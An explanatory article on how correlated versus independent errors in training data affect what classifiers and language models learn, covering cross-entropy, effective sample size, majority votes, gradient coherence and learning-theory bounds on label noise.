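# Correlated systematic errors versus independent noise in model training data

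## What counts as an error in training data, and when errors are correlated

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These examples nearly always contain mistakes, such as a photograph with the wrong caption, an encyclopaedia article with the wrong date, or a worked sum with a slip in one line. A model can learn from data with many mistakes and still answer correctly most of the time, but the same number of mistakes can also make it reliably wrong. Much of the difference depends on whether the mistakes are correlated. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but when the same mistake repeats, little in the data distinguishes it from a fact, so the model tends to learn it.

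Developers can train a model on many people's writing, paid annotators' labels, or another model's output, and mistakes are more alike within some of these sources than within others.

### How training fits the answers in the data

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the label in the data and computes a loss, a number that measures how poorly they match. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the data. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the average loss, which is calculated the same way whether the labels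 are right or wrong.

A language model learns the same way, but from words instead of labels. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains that the model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training lowers the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The chapter adds that nothing in this procedure ensures that the text the model generates is true.

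Suppose that many training examples share one input, and that a fraction *p*ᵢ of them give answer *i*. If the model assigns that answer probability *q*ᵢ, its average loss on these examples is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is smallest when *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ for every answer. For example, if 40% of documents answer a question correctly and 60% give the same false answer, a model that assigns the two answers probabilities of 40% and 60% has an average loss of 0.67 (with natural logarithms). A model that assigns 70% to the correct answer and 30% to the false one has a higher loss, 0.87, so further training on the same documents would push it back towards 40% and 60%.

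Olmin and Lindsten (2021) state in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that cross-entropy and other "strictly proper" losses are minimized by predicting the true distribution of labels at each input. If the labels contain errors, the minimum moves to the distribution of the labels with errors included. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for a weaker property of language models. When the loss is at a minimum, the total probability the model assigns to all statements above some probability threshold must match their total frequency in the corpus. Otherwise, multiplying the probabilities of those statements by some common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss.

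Real networks come close to this picture, but a network that fits noisy labels can also reproduce the noise rate in its predictions. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took a standard collection of small photographs, reduced the labels to "animal" and "object", and changed the label of a random 30% of the cats to "object". They trained a network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it called roughly 30% of the cats objects and left the other animals largely alone, although no label identified which animals were cats. A classifier that returned the most common training label for cats would have made almost no mistakes, since 70% of the cats were labelled correctly.

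Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that their networks tended to predict the plurality label, the one most common among similar training examples, whether or not it had a majority. A simple method called nearest neighbours shows how a model can either reproduce random errors or average them out. Suppose 30% of the training labels are wrong at random. A program that labels a new cat photograph by copying the label of the single most similar training photograph inherits a wrong label about 30% of the time. If it takes a vote among fifty similar photographs, it almost never does. The effect of random errors therefore depends heavily on how far a model copies single examples and how far it pools many.

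### One question, 1,000 documents

Suppose 1,000 documents answer the same question, 400 of them correctly. In Case A, the other 600 are split evenly among twelve wrong answers, so each wrong answer appears in 5% of the documents. In Case B, all 600 give the same wrong answer. In both cases, 60% of the documents are wrong.

A model that fits the documents exactly also gives the right answer a probability of 40% in both cases. The answer it returns then depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding always returns the most probable answer, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Developers often sample at a "temperature" below one, which favours the more likely answers. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

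| | Case A: twelve wrong answers | Case B: one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | the right one (40% against 5%) | the wrong one (60% against 40%) |
| Right when sampling normally | 40% | 40% |
| Right when sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Lowest possible average loss | 2.16 | 0.67 |

The second row shows that a model that has fitted its data still gives each scattered error a 5% probability. These errors become less likely only when greedy decoding, a low temperature or pooling across similar examples favours the most common answer. Similarly, Olmin and Lindsten prove that evenly spread errors, up to a limit, leave a classifier's top answer unchanged but make the classifier less confident in it. In Case A, the model has only 40% confidence in the correct answer, even though the question has a definite one. The last row shows that the Case B corpus is easier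 to predict, although it contains just as many errors.

The example leaves several things out. A language model conditions on all the text that comes before, so the same question on a fan forum and in a medical textbook counts as two different inputs. If the wrong answers cluster on one kind of website, the model can learn to give them after that kind of text and the right answer elsewhere. A model can also learn from related questions, so one that has learnt to multiply from other documents need not rely on these 1,000 for a product. Training also has more than one stage. *Large Language Models* lists three: pretraining on a vast body of text, instruction tuning on examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, in which people usually mark which of two responses is better. The first two use cross-entropy and the third uses rewards. Kalai and colleagues note that after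 the third stage a model's probabilities may no longer match the frequencies in its data. They also note that this later training reduces some errors that models had copied from their corpus, such as common misconceptions.

Kalai and colleagues show that a language model trained only on true text would still produce falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives, because it can't use patterns to work out a date it has barely seen. The subject here is instead the mistakes that someone or something put into the training data.

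### Independent, systematic and correlated errors

An error is independent when neither its occurrence nor its form helps you predict the errors in other examples. If a typist copying a list of dates occasionally hits a wrong key, knowing that she typed 1937 for 1927 on one line does not help you guess where her next error will be or what it will look like.

A systematic error recurs in the same form whenever the same kind of input appears. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who sorts pictures into cats and dogs and marks every poodle as a cat, so that after seeing a few of his labels you can predict the rest.

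Correlated errors are a wider class. They are mistakes in different examples that tend to occur together or take the same form, usually because they share a source. The poodle labels are all correlated. So are the errors on twenty websites that copied the same wrong birth date from one encyclopaedia, though these follow no general rule about any kind of input. A tired annotator who makes assorted mistakes throughout an afternoon's batch also produces correlated errors, because the mistakes occur together even though they take different forms.

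Researchers who study classifiers use another set of terms for label noise, which is the mismatch between the labels in the data and the correct ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the three standard kinds.

- Uniform noise ignores the example altogether. With *K* classes and an error rate δ, each of the wrong labels turns up with probability δ/(*K*−1). A clerk who sometimes ticks a random box produces it.
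- Class-dependent noise depends on the true class and on nothing else about the example. A table gives, for each true class, the probability of each label. It typically arises when two classes look alike, as *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) puts it, and annotators confuse them.
- Input-dependent noise depends on the features of the example itself. The same paper's illustration is a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misread than a sharp one.

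Islam and colleagues produced the third kind on purpose, by damaging pictures and having a pool of classifiers label the results. As they lowered the contrast in a photograph of a dog, the fur and snout faded until only a silhouette remained, and it looked increasingly like a black cat. Specks of noise closed the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it resembled an 8. The shared cause of these errors is the image itself, so annotators who have never met can make the same mistake.

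The two vocabularies do not match exactly, because class-dependent noise can be independent in one respect and shared in another. Suppose annotators mislabel each lynx with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, and always write "cat" when they do. Which lynxes they mislabel is random, but the wrong label is always the same. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, use "spread" for how many different wrong labels a class's errors are divided among. Case A has a spread of twelve and Case B a spread of one. The numbers in the table would be the same even if the 600 authors in Case B had each made the error without reading the others.

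A model can learn a systematic labeling error as a rule only if the input contains whatever triggers the error. Suppose an annotator mislabels every picture she handles on a Tuesday. The error is systematic, but if the pictures carry no date and Tuesday's pictures look like any others, the model cannot predict which labels are wrong, so the errors act as random noise. If she instead mislabels every poodle, the model can learn the error because poodles are recognizable in the pictures.

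### Who writes the data

Most pretraining text comes from a very large number of people. *Large Language Models* describes corpora built mainly from web pages, with books, Wikipedia, academic papers, computer code and social media added. One of them, Dolma, has three trillion tokens. Many authors with different teachers, sources and typing habits should make many different mistakes. But the chapter points out that a disproportionate share of the text comes from authors in the United States and other developed countries, so the authors are not a random sample of humanity.

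Far fewer people decide which documents stay in a training corpus than write them. Developers filter documents with classifiers that score quality, and they often train these classifiers to favour text that resembles Wikipedia, books and particular websites. The chapter calls quality "of course subjective". So even a corpus written by millions of people is filtered by one set of preferences, and any bias in the filter affects every document in the same direction.

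Paid annotators are fewer still, and they usually work from the same instructions. If an instruction is wrong or vague, everyone who follows it can make the same error. At the extreme, a single generator model produces the training data for another model, so every example comes from one set of parameters. A misconception in those parameters will tend to appear wherever the topic does, and generating more documents doesn't provide an independent check on it. Statisticians describe this loss of information as a small effective sample size. The number of authors is an imperfect guide to how similar the errors are, because a generator can still make random errors through sampling, and human authors copy from one another.

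### Errors where no answer is correct

Many of the questions a model learns to handle have no factually correct answer, such as how long a reply should be, which side of a political dispute should come first, or whether a story should end happily. An error in these matters is a departure from a chosen target, such as a developer's written specification or the spread of views and styles among many human authors. People who choose different targets will disagree about what the errors are.

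When training data should reflect a range of answers, the dataset can be wrong even if each example is acceptable. If a generator model is asked a thousand times to name a vegetable and always replies "carrot", each reply is correct, but the dataset lacks the variety that a thousand people would have shown. Checking the replies one at a time would not reveal this error.

Language models' answers do cluster in this way. For *The One-Word Census* (2026), researchers asked 105 language models for one-word answers to questions with no correct answer. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies. Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain the clustering. If answers had been sampled from the same candidates in proportion to their frequency, the models' favourite would have averaged 12% of replies, but it actually averaged 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot",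 yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Because the study compared the answers with word counts and not with a survey of people, it measures how alike the models are, and only indirectly how their variety compares with that of people.

Suppose the question in Case A is instead "What is the best novel ever written?" and the thirteen answers are honest opinions. Favouring the plurality answer removed scattered errors when the question had a correct answer, but now it removes the opinions of 600 people out of 1,000. When no answer is correct, removing the less common answers can itself do harm.

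### The claim to be examined

The claim is that models learn repeated errors in their training data but mostly do not learn scattered ones. The forum post *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes a blunt version of the first part from the *List of Lethalities*, a catalogue of the dangers of advanced AI: people who rate a model's answers make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and a model that learns faithfully from their ratings learns those errors too.

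Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effects of random and coherent errors on small language models, using mathematical problems that appeared in the data once with a correct solution and once with a false one. Among the four main model sizes, only the largest favoured the correct solutions over random errors, and by a modest margin. None favoured them over a coherent false rule, meaning one wrong rule applied in the same way to every problem of a type, although correct solutions were favoured over a false rule constructed differently. Krestnikov concludes that false structure goes unfiltered only when it is consistent or learnable, with that one exception.

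## Why independent errors average out and shared errors do not

An average is much simpler than a neural network, but it also cancels scattered errors and preserves repeated ones. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the year a bridge opened, and each estimate is the true year plus an error. Assume for now that these errors average zero across the population the people come from, and that their variance, the average squared error, is σ². With σ = 10, a typical estimate is off by about ten years.

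Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's error does not help you predict another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. Here there are *n* variances of σ² and, counting each pair in both orders, *n*(*n*−1) covariances of ρσ². The sum of the errors therefore has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n*−1)ρσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*²:

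Var(mean) = σ²/*n* + (*n*−1)ρσ²/*n* = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/*n*

As more people join, the term (1−ρ)σ²/*n* shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. Each person's error can be split into a private part and a part that everyone shares, perhaps because they all read the same guidebook. Averaging shrinks the private part but not the shared part. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove an equivalent identity for right and wrong answers, and add that it holds even if some pairs are more strongly correlated than others, as long as ρ is the average correlation.

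With 1,000 independent estimates of the bridge's opening year, the mean typically misses by 0.3 years. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, the mean typically misses by 2.3 years, and a million estimates would reduce that only to 2.2.

### Many documents by one author

Training data usually contains several documents by the same author, whose errors resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. In 1965 Leslie Kish proposed a correction called the design effect, the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of a mean. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same individual. If each author wrote *m* documents, the design effect is 1 + (*m*−1)ρ. Here ρ is the intraclass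 correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between authors. Dividing the number of documents by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m*−1)ρ)

For illustration, take ρ = 0.05:

| Authors | Documents each | Total documents | Effective documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 168 |
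| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 |

A single author's documents can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 20 here. Bay and Yearick show that they reach half this limit after (1−ρ)/ρ documents, or 19. Documents from new authors add more than further documents from the same authors, because each new author raises the limit on the total. If the 100 authors in the table each wrote ten more documents, the effective number would rise from 690 to about 1,030. If 100 new authors wrote those documents instead, it would rise to about 1,380.

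The correlation ρ between errors depends on the kind of mistake. For typing slips, ρ is close to 0, so a thousand pages by one typist are nearly as good as a thousand by different typists. If that typist wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1927, ρ for that date is close to 1, and the thousand pages give about as much evidence about the date as one page. The effective sample size of a corpus therefore depends on the kind of error.

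### A bias that more data does not reveal

The design effect measures lost precision. It doesn't measure fixed bias, which can be impossible to detect from the data alone. Suppose one author believes the bridge opened two years later than it did, and her estimates scatter around that date by about ten years. A statistician who had only 1,000 of her estimates would calculate a standard error of about 0.3 years, but the average would be off by about two years. With 10,000 estimates, the standard error would fall to 0.1 years, and the average would still be about two years off. The bias shifts all her estimates equally, so their scatter doesn't reveal it.

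More authors would help only if their biases differed. Suppose that a popular encyclopaedia gives the year when construction began, and everyone copies the date from it. If the resulting bias is *b*, the expected squared error of the mean over *J* authors with *n* documents in all is

*b*² + ρσ²/*J* + (1−ρ)σ²/*n*

Adding documents shrinks the last term, and adding authors shrinks the middle term as well. Only a source that did not rely on the encyclopaedia, such as a newspaper from the opening day, could reveal the shared error *b*.

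### Majority votes

When a question has two possible answers, a majority vote takes the place of the average. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, assumes that voters decide independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as voters are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct ones approaches the coin's bias, which is above one half.

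Suppose 11 sources are each wrong 30% of the time. If they are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six of them err, which happens about 8% of the time. With 51 such sources, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If the sources all copy one another, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, however many sources there are.

Sources can also be correlated without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret voting stops voters from influencing each other but does not make their votes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Jurors who never speak to each other can all believe the same lying witness. The entry also describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Making the votes independent requires holding the shared evidence fixed, but in some cases that evidence is misleading, and each juror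 is then more likely to be wrong than right.

The pairwise correlation between sources' errors does not by itself determine how often the majority is wrong. In both examples below, each of 11 sources is wrong 30% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two sources' errors is 0.2.

- **Occasional copying.** On one question in five, all the sources copy the same text. On the others they are independent. The majority is wrong about 12% of the time.
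- **Hard questions.** The sources never copy, but half of the questions are hard. Each source errs 50.5% of the time on the hard questions and 9.5% on the easy ones. The majority is wrong about 26% of the time.

With an unlimited number of sources, the error rate would fall to 6% under occasional copying but rise to 50% with the hard questions, which is worse than asking one source. Kaniovski (2008) proves two theorems in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* from the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations. In one, positive correlation makes a competent jury worse, and adding members can do harm up to a certain size. In the other, correlation has no effect. The theorems differ because pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more voters err together. Ladha's 1992 extension of Condorcet's theorem, as described in *Majority Correctness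 in Social Networks* (2026), gives conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which a majority still beats the average voter.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by Kish's formula their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not have raised that above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted an answer as right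 if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the error rate a panel of unlimited size could reach. If each agent is right 80% of the time, most of the correlations measured between open-weight models of different families would leave the panel with 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate, or roughly 4% to 18%. The error rate of independent voters would approach zero.

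### Gradients add up in the same way

Training also involves a sum. For each example, the program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that describes how the loss would change if that parameter changed. It adds up the gradients for a batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss. A change that would lower the loss on many examples is therefore larger than a change that would lower it on only one.

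Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, works out how much larger. The squared length of the summed gradient equals the squared lengths of the individual gradients plus the dot products of all the pairs. If *m* gradients have the same length *g*, and the average cosine of the angle between two of them is *c* (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), the squared length of the sum is

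*m*·*g*²·(1 + (*m*−1)*c*)

The bracket is Kish's design effect with *c* in place of ρ. Correlation was harmful in the average because it preserved shared errors. In the summed gradient, it preserves whatever the examples share, true or false. If 600 gradients of equal length are at right angles to each other, their sum is about 24 times as long as one gradient. The sum is about 136 times as long if their average cosine *c* is 0.05, and 600 times as long if they are identical. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a measure of this alignment called coherence, which is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel completely.

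We can calculate the cancellation for the 1,000 documents in Cases A and B, of which 400 give the right answer and 600 a wrong one. A model gives each possible answer a score, then computes probabilities from the scores. With cross-entropy loss, a document raises the score of the answer it contains in proportion to 1 − *q* and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to *q*, where *q* is the model's current probability for the answer whose score is changing. Suppose the model starts with 13 equally likely answers, so *q* is 1/13 for each.

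In Case A, each wrong answer appears in 50 documents, which together raise its score by 46 units. The 550 documents with other wrong answers lower it by 42, so the 600 wrong documents raise it by only 4 overall. The 400 correct documents lower it by 31. In Case B, all 600 wrong documents give the same answer and raise its score by 554, while the correct documents lower it by 31. The right answer's score rises by 323 in both cases, so it ends up far above the score of any wrong answer in Case A but below that of the shared wrong answer in Case B.

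Chatterjee tested the argument on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits by shuffling 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the labels at random. The network learned the untouched labels faster than the shuffled ones, as the argument predicts, but with enough training it fitted every label, so cancellation slowed the learning of scattered errors without preventing it. The network was small, and Chatterjee presents the calculation as a heuristic because the similarity of two examples' gradients changes as the network trains. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the same cancellation is one reason classifiers tolerate many random labels, though they then need more correct examples. Learning theory can also estimate how many more.

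### A language model does not take an average

A language model learns how often each answer appears in its sources rather than averaging the answers. If half of the documents date the bridge's opening to 1920 and half to 1930, the model gives each year a probability of 50%. In the calculation above, the scores likewise stop changing only once the probabilities match the frequencies in the documents. A model that predicts a number by minimizing squared error would instead answer 1925, the mean of the two dates, which appears in none of the documents.

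*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when several experts each label an equal share of the examples, the model that minimizes cross-entropy reproduces the average of their probability distributions. It also proves that if the model samples from this average distribution unchanged, its expected score on any task is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

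A low temperature changes this, because it works like a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues show that it can even correct a single expert if the expert's errors are random. Suppose one author knows the right answer but, 65% of the time, picks one of the 13 possible answers at random. He gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, exactly as in Case A. Because the right answer is the most likely one, a model trained only on his documents will usually give it at a low temperature, which makes the model much more reliable than he was. Independent errors can therefore be corrected even with one author, but 600 authors who share a misconception produce Case B.

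Drawing many answers and keeping the most common one has a similar effect to a low temperature, so it helps in Case A and hurts in Case B. In Case B, a vote among 11 draws is right about 25% of the time and a vote among 101 draws about 2% of the time, even though the draws are independent. More draws make the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, which is wrong in Case B.

Bay and Yearick found both patterns in records of a small language model that attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right for 45% of the problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, the right answer was in the minority but was still the most common because the wrong answers were scattered. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems,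 so on many of them the model could produce the right answer but gave a particular wrong one more often. More attempts did not help on those problems, and the success rate of the vote levelled off after about 64 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their theory on chess. They trained one network each on games between people rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two networks played at a rating of about 1500, better than anyone whose games they had seen. The network trained on the weakest players chose a chess engine's preferred move 30% of the time at that temperature, up from 23% at a temperature of 1. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that voting helps less there because stronger players' games are less varied, and they found that those players' moves did vary less in common positions.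 But they did not vary diversity separately from skill in the chess experiments, so this explanation is still a hypothesis for chess. In a small artificial classification task, the model surpassed its experts when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low.

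## What learning theory proves about random and systematic label errors

When many examples have the same input, scattered label errors cancel through averaging. But most inputs in real data, such as photographs, occur only once, so a model has to combine information from similar examples, and its success depends on which rules it can learn. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a program needs to find a good rule, covers this case. Its theorems about label noise differ mainly in how much they allow the errors to depend on the input.

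### Random flips

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by their appearance. He has *N* candidate rules, one of which is correct, and he learns from travellers whose luggage he has searched. Each search gives the wrong result with probability η, independently of the traveller and of the other searches. He may overlook a stash, or someone may have hidden contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. He wants a rule that misjudges at most a share *e* of travellers, and accepts a small probability δ of ending up with a worse one.

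If the searches were perfect, he could cross out every rule that contradicted an example. With errors, even the correct rule contradicts some examples, so he picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Suppose a rule misjudges a share *d* of travellers. It disagrees with a search result either when the rule is wrong and the search is right, which happens at rate *d*(1−η), or when the rule is right and the search is wrong, which happens at rate (1−*d*)η. Together:

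disagreement rate = η + *d*(1−2η)

If η is below one half, this rate rises with *d*, so the classifier that agrees best with the noisy labels in the long run is also the most accurate on clean data. Theorists call this property immunity.

The noise does shrink the measured gap between good and bad rules. With η = 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the search results, and a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers disagrees with 38%. The gap is 8 percentage points, compared with 20 if the searches were perfect. Chance fluctuations in a measured rate are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as many examples. In general the factor is 1/(1−2η)², which is 25 at a flip rate of 40% and 2,500 at 49%. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out that at 50% every label is a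 fair coin toss, so nobody can learn anything from the labels.

A standard bound on chance fluctuations turns Angluin and Laird's argument into a number of examples that is always enough:

*n* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (*e*²(1−2η)²)

With 1,000 candidate rules, *e* = 20% and δ = 2%, the formula gives about 580 examples without noise and about 3,600 at η = 0.3. Increasing the number of candidate rules to a million raises the second figure only to about 5,800. Laird later improved the dependence on *e* from 1/*e*² to 1/*e*. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalizes his result to infinite sets of rules by replacing the number of rules with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

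The official doesn't need to know η, because the lowest disagreement rate among all his rules estimates it. He may have trouble finding the rule with that rate, though. Angluin and Laird prove that for one simple family of rules the search is NP-complete, so no known program does it quickly in every case. Their sample-size theorem guarantees that the data are enough to identify a good rule, but a particular training method may still miss it.

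Immunity also holds with more than two classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, consider *K* classes and uniform noise that replaces a share α of the labels. If the correct labels at some input have probability *p* of being class *k*, the noisy labels there have probability

α/(*K*−1) + *c*·*p*, where *c* = 1 − α*K*/(*K*−1)

As long as *c* is positive, a class that is more probable in the clean labels is also more probable in the noisy ones. The value of *c* is positive whenever α is below (*K*−1)/*K*, or 90% for ten classes. In Case A, with thirteen possible answers and 60% errors, *c* is 0.35, the right answer's 40% probability minus the 5% probability of each wrong answer.

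Priebe and colleagues conclude that deep networks trained on such labels reach the best possible accuracy as the amount of training data grows without limit, if the networks' probability estimates converge to the true noisy probabilities. Other theorists have proved such convergence for certain network designs and training procedures, but it doesn't hold for every network in practice. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network that fitted every wrong label on the cats in its training set, and it then mislabeled new cats about as often as the training cats had been mislabeled.

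### Flip rates that depend on the class

Suppose annotators sort photographs of cats and lynxes. They label 40% of the lynxes "cat", chosen at random, and never make the opposite mistake. A clear photograph of a lynx still gets the right label 60% of the time. But if one kind of blurry photograph shows a lynx 70% of the time, annotators label only 42% of those photographs "lynx". The classifier with the highest accuracy on the noisy labels therefore answers "cat" for all of them and is wrong on 70%.

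Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove when such a reversal can happen. If the correct class of every input is certain, a reversal is impossible as long as the right label is more common than any single wrong one, for every class and at every input. If correct classes can be uncertain, a reversal is ruled out only when the errors at each input are spread evenly over all the wrong labels and the total error rate, which may vary between inputs, is below (*K*−1)/*K*. Any bias towards one wrong label can make the wrong class look more likely at an input where two classes are nearly tied.

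If the flip rates are known, the classifier can correct for the tilt. In the example, the noisy probability of "lynx" is always 0.6 times the clean one, so the classifier can lower its threshold from 50% to 30%. With many classes, the flip rates form a table with one row per true class. Multiplying the clean probabilities by this table gives the noisy ones. If the table has an inverse, multiplying the noisy probabilities by it recovers the clean ones.

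A developer can also correct the loss during training. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) trace this approach to work including that of Natarajan and colleagues in 2013. In the example, the program would score a photograph labelled "cat" as usual. For a photograph labelled "lynx", it would take five thirds of the usual "lynx" loss and subtract two thirds of the "cat" loss. Averaged over the annotators' errors, a true lynx contributes exactly the loss it would with a correct label. The correction removes the bias, but the larger weights make the training signal more variable, so training still needs more data than it would with correct labels.

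If annotators label every lynx "cat", raising the error rate on lynxes from 40% to 100%, the error can no longer be corrected. Cats and lynxes then have identical rows in the table, so the table has no inverse, and the labels can't be used to tell the two animals apart even if the flip rates are known exactly.

Developers rarely know the flip rates. They can estimate them from anchor points, which are inputs whose class is certain. If 40% of the photographs that unmistakably show lynxes have the label "cat", the flip rate for lynxes is about 40%. This works because class-dependent noise has, by assumption, the same rate for clear and blurry lynxes. Ignoring unequal flip rates α and β has a limited cost if both are below one half. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Lugosi that puts the error rate, with unlimited data, at the best possible rate multiplied by

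1 + 2|α−β| / (1 − 2·max(α, β))

In the cat and lynx example the factor is 5, so the noise can raise the error rate to at most five times the best possible rate. This limit holds because it applies to each input where the noisy labels reverse the answer. If the best possible error rate is zero, so that every photograph is unambiguous, the unequal noise rates cause no lasting increase in error.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

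Valiant proposed a much harsher model in 1985. Independently for each example, with probability η, an adversary who knows the correct rule and how the learning program works replaces the example with anything he likes. Kearns and Li prove in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can achieve an error rate below *e* only if η is below *e*/(1+*e*). For 90% accuracy, η must be below about 9.1%. With random label flips, a learner can reach the same accuracy at any flip rate below 50%, given enough data.

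The proof builds two worlds that generate identical data. Suppose a learner studies samples of edible mushrooms and samples of poisonous ones. In World 1, the edible mushrooms are 90% brown and 10% red, and the poisonous ones are 90% white and 10% yellow. In World 2, red and yellow are swapped.

Suppose the adversary now corrupts one draw in eleven. In World 1, he puts yellow mushrooms in the edible samples, which end up 82% brown, 9% red and 9% yellow. In World 2, he puts red ones in, and the mixture is the same. He does the reverse with the poisonous samples, adding red in World 1 and yellow in World 2, so they also look the same in both worlds. The learner therefore can't tell the worlds apart with any number of samples. However it classifies red and yellow mushrooms, in one of the worlds it will misjudge at least 10% of the edible ones or at least 10% of the poisonous ones.

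This adversary has unlimited computing power but only repeats the same two mistakes at every opportunity, so simple repetition is enough to reach the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the amount of data needed also grows as the noise rate approaches the limit from below, roughly as the inverse square of the remaining distance. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) likewise describes the noise rate in several adversarial models as essentially a lower bound on the error rate that any learner can achieve.

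Kearns and Li also prove that, given enough examples, a rule that nearly minimizes disagreements with the training data has an error rate below *e* whenever η, the rate of bad examples, is below *e*/4. So even if an adversary chooses 2% of the examples, the learner can keep its error rate to about 8%.

### Errors that depend on the input

Most real label errors are neither purely random nor chosen by an adversary. Im and Grigas cite a statistical test by Chen and colleagues that rejected the hypothesis that label noise in real datasets depends only on the true class.

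With enough data, a model can overcome some kinds of input-dependent noise. If annotators flip both possible labels at the same rate at each input, and that rate is always below one half, the correct label remains the more common one at every input. For example, if doctors misread blurry X-rays 45% of the time and sharp ones 5% of the time, a model trained on their readings can still approach the best possible accuracy, though it needs many more blurry examples.

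Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can fail when the error rate exceeds one half at some inputs, even if the average rate stays below one half. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, *a* and *b*, whose correct labels are both "yes". Input *a* makes up 10% of the data and has the wrong label 60% of the time. Input *b* makes up the other 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that answers "no" to *a* and "yes" to *b* disagrees with only 47.2%. The method would therefore settle on the wrong rule, and more data would make this more certain.

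Im and Grigas ask whether any method could avoid such failures with noisy labels alone. They assume two classes and require only that the two flip rates at each input add up to at most ρ, which is below 1. They prove that no method can guarantee an expected error rate less than ρ/16 above the best possible, no matter how many examples it has.

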